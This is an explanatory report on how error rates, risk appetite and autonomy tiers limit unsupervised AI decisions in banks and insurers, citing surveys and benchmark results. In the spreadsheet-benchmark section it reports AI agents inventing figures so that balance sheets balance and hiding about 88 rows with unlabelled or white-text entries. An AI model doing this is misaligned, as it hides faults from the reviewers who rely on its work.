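# Error rates and risk tolerance as limits on unsupervised AI use in finance and insurance

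## What do error rates, risk tolerance and unsupervised use mean here?

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and which insurance claims to pay. In some of these jobs, an employee must approve each AI output before it takes effect. In others, the output takes effect without that approval, which this report calls unsupervised use. How far a firm can go with unsupervised use depends largely on how often the system errs and how much damage from errors the firm is willing to bear.

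### A loan and a claim

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a $15,000 car loan. She uploads her payslips and three months of bank statements. Software extracts her income and regular outgoings from these documents and fetches her credit history from a credit bureau. A model turns this information into a score that estimates the chance she will fail to repay. A program compares the score with the bank's cutoff and recommends approval or refusal. A person or another program makes the recommendation final. The bank then writes to her and, if the loan is approved, pays out the money.

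Now suppose a washing-machine hose bursts and floods a kitchen. The homeowner reports the damage through his insurer's app, with photographs and a plumber's invoice. Software extracts the date, the cause and the amounts, checks whether the policy covers this kind of water damage, and estimates the repair cost. It may recommend paying $3,200, paying less, or refusing. Again a decision follows, and then a payment or a refusal letter. If no employee touches the file from start to finish, insurers call it straight-through processing. (Fixed rules can do that too, so straight-through processing isn't by itself evidence of AI.)

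AI can do any of these steps, but a mistake at the end is much harder to reverse than one at the start. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, grade twelve classes of action by how hard they are to reverse. The paper is a working draft from September, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Five of the classes cover most of what happens to the loan and the claim.

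| Step | Loan | Claim | Reversibility, after Hsu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract data | Read income from payslips | Read cause and cost from the invoice | Not applicable: nothing has changed yet |
| Recommend | Suggest approval or refusal | Suggest an amount or a refusal | Fully reversible |
| Decide | Close the application | Close the claim | Semi-reversible |
| Act: tell the customer | Send the decision | Send the decision | Hard to reverse |
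| Act: move money | Pay out the loan | Pay the claim | Irreversible |

An error rate is the share of outputs or decisions that are wrong, and it means little without knowing what the firm counts. Suppose a bank's software reads 30 fields from each loan file and gets 1% of fields wrong. If the errors are independent, about 26% of files contain at least one (1 − 0.99^30). Most of these errors probably won't change the loan decision, so the error rate per decision is likely much lower than 26%.

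### False approvals and false denials

A wrong decision can be a false approval or a false denial. A false approval is a decision to grant something the firm should have refused, such as a loan to someone who will default or a payment on a claim the policy doesn't cover. A false denial is a decision to refuse something the firm should have granted.

Here are two imaginary systems, each deciding the same 1,000 loan applications. In truth 800 of the applicants would repay and 200 would default.

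| Outcome | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 780 | 720 |
| Would repay, refused (false denial) | 20 | 80 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 180 |
| Would default, approved (false approval) | 80 | 20 |
| Total wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both systems are 90% accurate, but System A lends to 40% of the people who will default, while System B lends to 10% of them. System B also turns away more good customers, 10% against 2.5% for System A. A lender can often shift errors this way without changing the model, by lowering the cutoff, which is the highest estimated chance of default it will accept.

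Accuracy hides the difference because it implicitly weights every error equally, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out. For a lender, different errors have different costs. In the cost model of *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), a missed default loses money in proportion to the credit line, while a wrong refusal loses, among other things, the profit on a customer who would have repaid.

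Published results show the same pattern. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares eight classifiers, including a simple Bayesian model with 80.4% accuracy and a small neural network with 80.3%. Their precision and recall figures imply that, per 1,000 cases, the Bayesian model makes about 25 false positives and 171 false negatives, while the neural network makes about 50 and 147. The total number of errors is almost the same, but the neural network makes about twice as many false positives.

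Sources differ on whether bad loans are false positives or false negatives. The text of *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes a false negative as a creditworthy client whom the lender rejects. However, positives make up only about 22% of the cases in its table, which looks much more like a default rate than a share of good customers, so the table may well use the opposite convention. *The more the merrier* (2025), on credit scoring, treats repayment as the positive outcome, so its false positives are bad loans. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), on credit-risk models, the bad loans are the false negatives. The terms "false approval" and "false denial" avoid this confusion because they name what happened to the applicant.

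An error rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. The main model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gets 404 of 6,517 decisions wrong, an error rate of 6.2% per decision. Of those errors, 364 are missed defaults, roughly a quarter of all the people who defaulted. The other 40 are good applicants whom the model would decline, less than 1% of those who didn't default. A manager who saw only the 6.2% would not know either of these rates.

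Lenders mostly see one of the two errors. A false approval eventually shows up as an unpaid loan, but a false denial goes undetected because nobody finds out whether the refused applicant would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, notes the resulting selection bias in models that learn only from approved applicants. To address this, it scored 264 rejected applicants with the existing model, and the scores agreed well with the original rejections. This agreement between the model and the earlier human judgement can't establish that either was right, since none of the 264 got a loan to repay.

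In insurance, unlike in lending, wrongful refusals are probably easier to detect than wrongful approvals. A homeowner whose valid claim the insurer refuses knows about the burst hose and can complain, while someone who receives money for an invalid claim has little reason to mention it. The standard of correctness also differs, because whether a claim deserved payment depends on the policy and on what already happened, while whether a loan was a mistake depends partly on what happens later.

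### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

No firm gets its error rate to zero, so somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a firm's board is willing to take to pursue the firm's aims. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit the firm sets on loss or error in a particular activity.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, avoids the term "risk tolerance" because authors give these terms slightly different meanings. It uses "risk limits" for the numbers that divide a firm's overall appetite among its businesses. The *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, uses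 appetite, tolerance and limits. Appetite means the overall principles, tolerance means the boundaries that follow from them, in words or numbers, and limits are finer boundaries, such as those for one line of business. The measurable sense of tolerance used here includes both the NAIC's numerical tolerances and its limits.

Beazley's *Solvency and Financial Condition Report 2025* (2026) shows how an insurer sets out its risk appetites and tolerances. Beazley, a specialist insurer, has a high appetite for insurance risk, which is its business. Its appetite is low for operational risk (failures of people, processes and systems) and very low for liquidity risk (not having cash when bills fall due). For liquidity risk it also sets two tolerances. Liquidity must exceed 115% of requirements even under stress, and the group's liquidity coverage ratio must not fall below 125%. A faulty claims system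 would presumably count as operational risk, for which Beazley mentions quantifiable indicators but gives no figures. An outsider therefore can't tell from that entry how many wrong claims decisions Beazley would tolerate.

Hsu and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that wants to use AI on payment exceptions, which are payments that need sorting out because something went wrong in processing. The bank's risk appetite is "no autonomous movement of funds", plus human approval for any message to a customer. To turn this into a tolerance for error, the bank would need to add a number. As a purely illustrative figure, it might let the system misclassify at most 5 exceptions in 1,000, measured monthly. Only with a limit like this can a manager judge whether a measured error rate is good enough.

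### Wrong estimates, invented statements and wrong actions

People use "AI" for at least three sorts of system in finance, and these go wrong in different ways.

A scoring model is a statistical model that outputs a number, such as a probability of default or of fraud. Its characteristic error is a wrong estimate. A single default doesn't show that an estimate was wrong, because about one in twenty borrowers with a 5% chance of default can be expected to default. A bank has to compare the estimates with the results for a group of borrowers. If it lends to 1,000 people whom the model scored at 5%, and 90 of them default instead of about 50, the estimates were too low. Scoring errors therefore tend to be discovered late, after they have affected many cases.

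Generative AI produces text or images, and banks and insurers mostly use it to draft, summarise and answer questions. Its characteristic error is an invented statement, as when a claim summary mentions a police report nobody filed. One such statement is enough to count as a failure, and a reader with the file can catch it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a system that drafts accounts of suspicious transactions for a bank's financial-crime team. They make "no fabricated facts" a pass-or-fail condition, so good average performance can't offset a fabrication.

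Estimates can be right when statements are wrong, and vice versa. For example, a bank might be right to refuse a loan but send a letter that blames a missed payment that never happened. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* therefore tests the predictions and also audits the explanations that a language model writes about credit risk.

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through tools, for example by updating records or sending payments. Its characteristic error is a wrong action, such as paying a plumber's invoice twice or closing the wrong file. This can happen even when the estimate and summary are correct. Agents usually run on a language model, so they can also turn errors in estimates or text into actions. A person can correct an invented account number in a draft, but an agent that puts it in a payment instruction can send money to a stranger.

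This means that technical sophistication is a poor guide to danger. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, makes the point in a November 2026 framework for its examiners: a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. (The OCC writes "Super Intelligence" for AI. This has been the US administration's official term since autumn 2026, and it implies nothing about how capable a system is.)

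### Five tiers of autonomy

Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers, T0 to T4, to describe how much a system does before a person steps in, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. They adapted the tiers from engineering scales such as the one for automated driving. Each tier specifies what the agent does and who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the system does | Who takes over | Financial example |
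| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nobody needs to: a person is doing the task | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call, and an analyst publishes it under their own name |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person | A tool drafts one email about a fee change, and the client's manager edits and sends it |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action | The person | A loan-origination agent pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, pausing before each write to the bank's systems |
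| T3 | Handles the whole task, and calls for help when uncertain or when a preset trigger fires | The person, after a handoff | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons, and escalates any alert with a restricted security or an unknown pattern |
| T4 | Acts inside fixed limits with no approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person gets notice afterwards | A card-fraud model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, under preset rules |

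A tier applies to a particular deployment, meaning a system as a given firm has set it up, so the same vendor's product could be T1 at one bank and T3 at another. If nobody has specified a deployment's limits, it has the status "unprofiled" instead of a tier. The tier is one entry in what the paper calls an Agent Reliability Profile, a record of what an agent may do, backed by evidence that ranges from the firm's own statements to independent tests.

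Regulators and firms often use the phrase "human-in-the-loop". It means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system carries it out, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the OCC document by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Hsu and colleagues put this at T2, but only if the approvals are real. If the logs show reviewers clicking "approve" by reflex, they count the deployment as T3, whatever its settings require.

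Human-on-the-loop means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. T3 is the closest fit. The term fits T4 less well, because nobody can step into a card decision that takes milliseconds. A person can still watch the stream of decisions and switch the system off, so a T4 system can have a human on the loop for the system as a whole but not for any single payment.

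Unsupervised use therefore starts at T3, and there it applies case by case. When the surveillance agent closes an alert by itself, that is unsupervised. When it escalates one to an analyst for a decision, it isn't. One might expect risk to rise steadily with the tier, but Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable, since the T4 design doesn't count on anyone paying attention. This seems plausible to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

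## How much do banks and insurers let AI decide alone?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that most banks and insurers use AI but give it little freedom to act. In the UK, 80% of the firms that answered a detailed survey had deployed AI agents, while 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Unsupervised use of AI is more common than that, partly because older systems such as card-fraud models have long acted alone within fixed rules.

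### What the surveys count

The UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks and insurers, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which asked about agents. Firms could report several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

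| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. But an agent that needs approval for certain actions presumably takes other actions without it, so at least a fifth of the firms probably have some unsupervised use, even if the agent only looks up a file. Agents that follow predefined rules may increase that share. Some may wait for an employee's approval, but others could be at T4, the highest autonomy tier.

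The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also found 2%, but it measured something different, so the matching figures don't show that nothing changed in two years. In 2024, 118 firms, 19 of them insurers, reported on all their uses of AI. They said that 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. If every firm had 50 AI systems, including one that was fully autonomous, 2% of systems would be fully autonomous, but 100% of firms would have one.

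A third figure appears to conflict with both. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" here includes much more than the "broad autonomy" of the UK survey. If agents that follow predefined rules count as autonomous, the UK share is at least 46%, which is closer to the Alliance's 58%.

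Larger surveys mostly cover whether firms use AI and what they use it for. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, of which 352 are financial firms and the rest are AI vendors, central banks and regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. These figures describe stages of adoption, but an agent that a firm uses everywhere may still need approval at every step. The law firm Burges Salmon thinks the more advanced group consists mostly of fintechs (young technology-based finance companies), whose specialised products have enough built-in rules to act alone in "well-defined, repeatable tasks".

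Deloitte's *AI Adoption in Financial Institutions* surveyed 87 banks and 49 insurers in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa in September 2025. Excluding generative AI, 67% of the banks and 57% of the insurers used AI in their models. Banks most often used AI for fraud detection and related checks (58% of banks, 30% of insurers), and insurers most often used it for customer experience (37% of insurers, 53% of banks). The survey covered what firms used AI for and what obstacles they faced, but not how much the systems decided alone.

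The best coverage of insurers comes from the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). It surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, which write about 80% of EU premiums, according to an estimate in Iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% had implemented generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. The other 36% were for customers, and three-quarters of those were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Lehtmets. When it announced the results, EIOPA (2026) described the insurers as cautious, with strong human oversight. But the survey covered only generative AI, so it would miss an older system that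 pays small claims by fixed rules.

All these percentages are shares of firms or uses, not of decisions. A card-fraud model that makes a million decisions a day counts as one use of AI, and so does a tool that drafts ten emails. The share of decisions that software makes alone could therefore be far higher than any of these figures.

### Why software blocks cards and people refuse claims

Practice varies between firms, but the usual division of work looks roughly like this.

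| Decision | Time available | What one mistake can cost | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block a card payment | Milliseconds | A delayed purchase, or one fraudulent payment | Software |
| Approve a small consumer loan | Seconds to days | Part or all of a small loan | Often software |
| Pay a small, simple claim | Minutes to days | A few hundred dollars | Often software |
| Refuse a claim | Days to weeks | A repair or a treatment the customer can't afford | Usually a person |
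| Approve a large company loan | Weeks | Millions of dollars | A person |
| Set the reserve for bad loans | Weeks | A misstatement in the bank's accounts | A person |

The entries at the top of the table are there because they require fast decisions. If a person had to approve each card payment, customers would have to wait at the till. The bank's realistic choices are therefore a model, a cruder fixed rule or no check at all.

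Speed can also be a reason for caution. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said agents bring new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace". An agent that makes the same mistake on every payment can make it thousands of times before anyone notices.

The size of a claim or loan matters because human review costs money. If half an hour of an employee's time costs an insurer $30, checking a $200 claim uses up 15% of its value. A bank that spends $10,000 analysing a $5 million company loan uses only 0.2% of the loan's value. So even if a model were equally accurate on both, it would make sense to review the loan and leave many of the small claims unreviewed.

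Insurers tend to automate payments before refusals, even though payments are harder to reverse on Hsu and colleagues' scale, which rates moving money as irreversible and closing a claim as semi-reversible. One reason is probably that a wrong payment costs the insurer a small, known amount, while a wrong refusal can leave a policyholder without surgery until an appeal succeeds. Laws on claims also encourage this order in some places.

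The reserve for bad loans is different, because a bank has plenty of time to estimate it and can correct the figure in its next accounts. But the reserve is one estimate for a whole portfolio, so automating the final decision saves little work, and a mistake can distort the bank's reported profit. Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) that auditors and regulators also need to know which factors the AI considered, how these led to the estimate, and why the result differs from one loan to the next. If the bank can't explain a model's estimate this way, the model is of limited use here, even if it predicts losses well.

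JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on *Financial Times* reporting. Algorithms have placed orders automatically for decades, so the restriction presumably applies to newer systems that would choose what to buy or sell. The article also describes a concern that programs responding to similar signals could all sell at once and make a market fall further.

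### What people still do in four deployments

"A person stays in charge" can describe very different jobs. In these four cases, people write, approve or sign different things.

At DBS, a Singaporean bank, specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to Hsu and colleagues. A credit assessment sets out a company's finances and the case for and against lending to it. An employee still has to check the agent's draft, and the bank still has to decide whether to lend. The main danger is that a wrong figure in the draft goes unnoticed and supports a bad loan.

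Lugo's sources describe how US banks commonly use AI in loan-loss work, but they don't name any banks. AI refreshes a borrower's credit score, updates the value of a property that secures a loan, checks whether that property is for sale, and compares terms across loan documents. People decide how much to set aside for losses, but they start from the output of statistical models. Nachand says these are largely the same models that banks used before the current wave of AI. He hasn't seen a bank correct its financial statements because of bad data from an AI model that estimates losses. That is only mildly reassuring, because banks rarely use AI for that estimate.

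Hsu and colleagues report that **Stripe**, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week and that a person reviews them first. This process is human-in-the-loop, at least formally, but the number of changes doesn't show how carefully the reviewers read them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective.

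**BNY.** About 20,000 employees of this US bank are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI. The bank has a dedicated process for approving releases, but an agent that passes once may then handle thousands of cases. Whether a BNY agent is unsupervised in the sense used here depends on whether people review its outputs after release.

In the first two cases, people still make the decision. Stripe's reviewers approve finished work, while BNY uses its release process to approve a system before it does the work.

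### Deliberate limits and slow adoption

The financial sector appears to restrict AI's authority to make decisions more than its use. In the 2026 UK survey, 86% of firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

The best evidence that firms are deliberately limiting AI, not just adopting it slowly, comes from UK firms' plans. Only 16% used agents for automated customer communications, but 34% did or planned to within a year. For executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% did or planned to. This suggests deliberate limits, because firms that were just slow would probably have more plans for these activities too. However, a year is a short horizon, and a firm that hasn't planned a use hasn't necessarily forbidden it.

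Financial firms also appear to worry about AI autonomy even without prompting from regulators. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a top risk. Traditional institutions were more concerned about this than regulators (60% to 42%). According to Nachand, the most cautious banks keep new AI tools out of financial reporting until the tools pass rigorous testing.

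*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked other companies' AI agents from customer accounts. The banks say they struggle to tell whether the customer authorised an agent's actions. The limit is deliberate, but it applies to outside agents and doesn't show how much the banks trust their own.

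Much of the rest looks like ordinary slowness in adopting technology. In the Cambridge survey, poor or missing data hinders 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of fintechs, which fits with the fintechs' lead in adopting agents. Deloitte found that 24% of firms blamed rigid existing processes, but only 3% of small banks did. Smaller firms are also catching up quickly. The share of small banks using AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 52% in 2025.

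The returns on AI are also unclear. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it difficult to measure the value of AI. About 40% of respondents said AI had increased their profits, and 43% saw no change. A manager who can't show that an assistant saves money will struggle to justify letting it act alone, whatever its error rate.

Some obstacles both slow firms' adoption of AI and give them reason to limit what it decides alone. More than half of Deloitte's respondents named transparency and explainability as a hurdle. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, and only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网财经. A bank that can't see how a supplier's model works may keep a person in charge on principle or because it hasn't finished its checks,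 and the surveys would record both cases the same way.

Firms may also use the word "agent" for different things, which makes all of this harder to judge. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because there is no clear definition and no good way to gauge returns. The Star reports that in December 2025 the research firm Gartner was predicting that 40% of financial firms would use agents by the end of 2026, yet the UK survey had already found 80% by October. Adoption may have been faster than Gartner expected, or the 105 firms that completed the long questionnaire may be unusually keen on AI. Many of them may also call a tool an agent when Gartner wouldn't. The 80% could include both a bank whose "agent" suggests replies to emails and a bank whose agent pays suppliers.

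## How often does AI get financial and insurance work wrong?

AI's error rate depends heavily on the kind of work. In tests from autumn 2026, the best AI models completed about 99% of simulated payment tasks, made the right payout decision on about 80% of insurance claims, and built an acceptable financial spreadsheet about 16% of the time.

These figures come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Several of the models below have successors, so each score applies only to the model and date given.

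### Payments, exams and research

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), from November, gave AI agents 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions. Its results include these:

| Model | Payment tasks completed | Payment tasks with a money error | Research questions passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 0% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
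| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% | 23.7% |

Fable 5.1 failed 8 of the 80 payment tasks, and its successor failed one. But other models on the market in the same month failed a quarter to half of the tasks. A bank's error rate therefore depends a lot on which model it buys.

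Eighty tasks are also too few to establish a very low error rate. A model with no money errors in 80 tasks could still have a true rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 errors in a million payments.

Models score even higher on finance exams, but they can pass these and still get much of an analyst's work wrong. *JFinBench* (2026), also from November, uses recent Japanese certification exams in finance. GPT-6 Astra scored about 97%, and Claude Fable 5 scored up to 96%. But Fable 5 scored only 56% in June on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), which tests a financial analyst's core tasks and gives credit for partly correct answers. When answers had to be perfect, every model scored below 46%. Vals AI found that models could handle simple retrieval but struggled with multi-step work that needs precise numbers and knowledge of industry conventions.

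### Insurance underwriting

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should cover an applicant, and on what terms. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that help with this work, using a fictional insurer of small businesses. The insurer had its own guidelines and a database of nine tables, and chartered underwriters checked that the tasks were realistic.

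Each of 13 models attempted 300 tasks, such as working out whether an applicant counts as a small business or which deductible to offer. GPT-4.1 played the underwriter and gave at most two facts at a time, so the model being tested had to ask the right questions. Another AI model then compared the tested model's answer with a reference answer. In trials, this judge agreed with an expert more than 95% of the time.

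The February 2026 scores ranged from 30% to about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 90.3% in the paper's table but 88.3% in its text. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 83.3%. The study gives no human score, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The study's account of what went wrong will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

In 32% of conversations, the agent made at least one tool error, such as a database query that failed. These errors were only weakly linked to wrong answers, because the better agents usually corrected the query.

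Invented facts were more damaging. When asked to recommend insurance products, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano responded 58–66% of the time with products that the insurer didn't sell. All of these were common elsewhere in the industry, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge instead of the firm's guidelines.

Models also did worse when the answer depended on the insurer's own rules. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no access to the insurer's data, rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all of the tasks with the least surprising answers right, but only 66% of those with the most surprising ones. Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 92% to 88%, although it had helped choose which answers counted as surprising.

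*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, also from February 2026, reports better results on 500 test cases. An AI agent working alone made the right decision in 92% of them. Adding a second AI to criticise its work raised this to 96% and cut the rate of unsupported statements from 11.3% to 3.8%. Manual underwriting scored 100%, presumably because human decisions served as the answer key.

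### Average accuracy and pass^k

A model can give different answers to the same question, and average accuracy doesn't reveal this. Pass^k does, because it measures the probability that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts.

Suppose Systems C and D both average 90% on 100 underwriting tasks. System C always fails the same 10 tasks and always gets the other 90 right, so its pass^4 (the share of tasks it gets right on all four attempts) is 90%. System D has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt, so its pass^4 is about 66% (0.9^4).

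When Dsouza and colleagues ran models up to four times on each task, correctness fell by roughly 20%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this would mean getting about 70% of tasks right every time. If its failures were purely random, the figure would be 61–66%. So it seems to have failed some tasks consistently, but many of its mistakes occurred in only some runs.

An insurer normally processes each application once, so average accuracy is still the better guide to how many errors it will make. But the insurer can do more about System C's errors, because it can find out which kinds of task go wrong and give those to people. System D's errors have no such pattern, and two identical applicants may get different decisions. A successful trial is also weaker evidence that System D is reliable, because System D could get the same application wrong the next day.

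### Claims decisions

*InsClaimBench* (October 2026) covers motor, property and health insurance. Its 3,780 claim files are synthetic but draw on real claim materials and insurance rules. For each claim, a model answers about 23 true-or-false questions about the rules, such as whether an expense falls under an exclusion. It also answers three broader questions, decides whether to pay, and calculates the amount.

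Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the right payout decision on 74–80% of claims. Human claims experts, who judged a sample of about a tenth of the case families, got 97% right. The best model got both the decision and the amount right on 73% of claims. Medical claims were the hardest, and the models decided 65–74% of them correctly. These figures don't separate false approvals from false denials.

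GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 37% of claims. In 48% of claims, it got at least one rule wrong and still made the right payout decision. An insurer that checked only the payouts would miss these mistakes, which could matter when it has to explain a refusal to a customer. (The experts' reported score for getting every rule right is 92%. This is hard to square with their 94% accuracy on individual rules, since they would have had to get most of the rules wrong in the remaining claims.)

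All six models were weakest at establishing what happened and what caused it, getting 70–76% of claims right on this task. In the earlier flooded kitchen example, this might mean deciding whether a burst hose or a slow leak ruined the floor.

### Financial spreadsheets

Analysts build spreadsheets to value companies, plan takeovers and judge whether a borrower can carry more debt. For *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) designed 25 such tasks. Experts did ten of them, and experts graded the human and AI versions against detailed scoring guides. The results are from April 2026.

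| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest to highest score | 67.6–88.6% | 49.2–80.6% | 35.3–76.1% |
| Quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

GPT-5.4 beat the experts on three of the ten tasks, and ten tasks are too few to conclude firmly that the experts are better. But its worst spreadsheet scored much lower than the experts' worst, and a firm that uses AI without review bears the consequences of its worst results as well as its average ones.

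The experts' spreadsheets worked properly, but some forecasts used crude assumptions, such as costs staying at a flat percentage of sales. The AI spreadsheets often had mechanical faults. Some contained fixed numbers instead of formulas, and some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had made up a figure. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels missing or in white text, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

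*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen et al., 2026) tested newer models in October. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks, and the hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. More than 20 agents, which combined eight models with various software, built spreadsheets from scratch. A spreadsheet passed if every numerical answer was right and it failed only a few of 128 other criteria, such as having formulas that a reviewer can follow. An AI judge assessed most of these criteria.

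The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16% of the tasks, though a task could fail for reasons other than wrong numbers. On numerical accuracy alone, the top agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks right, and 45% of the hard ones. This standard is still demanding, because one wrong answer makes the whole task wrong, and one task asks for 130 answers. The study has no human baseline, so it's unclear how many professionals would pass. The judge missed 11% of the faults that experts found, so the pass rates are probably too high.

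### Errors per statement and errors per memo

The unit also makes a large difference for written work. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies between June and August 2026, using only official company documents. An automated checker then compared 77,272 statements from the memos with the same documents.

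| Agent | Statements the documents contradict | Memos with at least one | Average number in those memos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.5 |

A typical memo has about 50 or 60 statements, so an error rate below 2% per statement leaves roughly 40% of memos with at least one false statement. A bank that sends whole memos to clients therefore faces a much higher error rate than someone who needs a single figure from a memo. The error count includes trivial contradictions but leaves out the 5–11% of statements that the checker couldn't settle. Human reviewers rechecked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188.

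GPT-5.5 made the most false statements but had the fewest memos containing any, because its errors were clustered in the same memos. If they had been spread at random, about two-thirds of its memos would have contained at least one. A third of its errors were claims that a company hadn't disclosed something it had in fact disclosed. In a memo about Home Depot, it made this mistake about the same sales figure in three sections.

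### Fewer slips, but still misreadings

Poeltl and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors in each MBABench-2.0 spreadsheet with wrong numbers. In 44% of cases the agent had misread the instructions, for example by paying employees a full monthly salary twice a month. In 28% it lacked professional judgement. For example, one agent compared a profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it.

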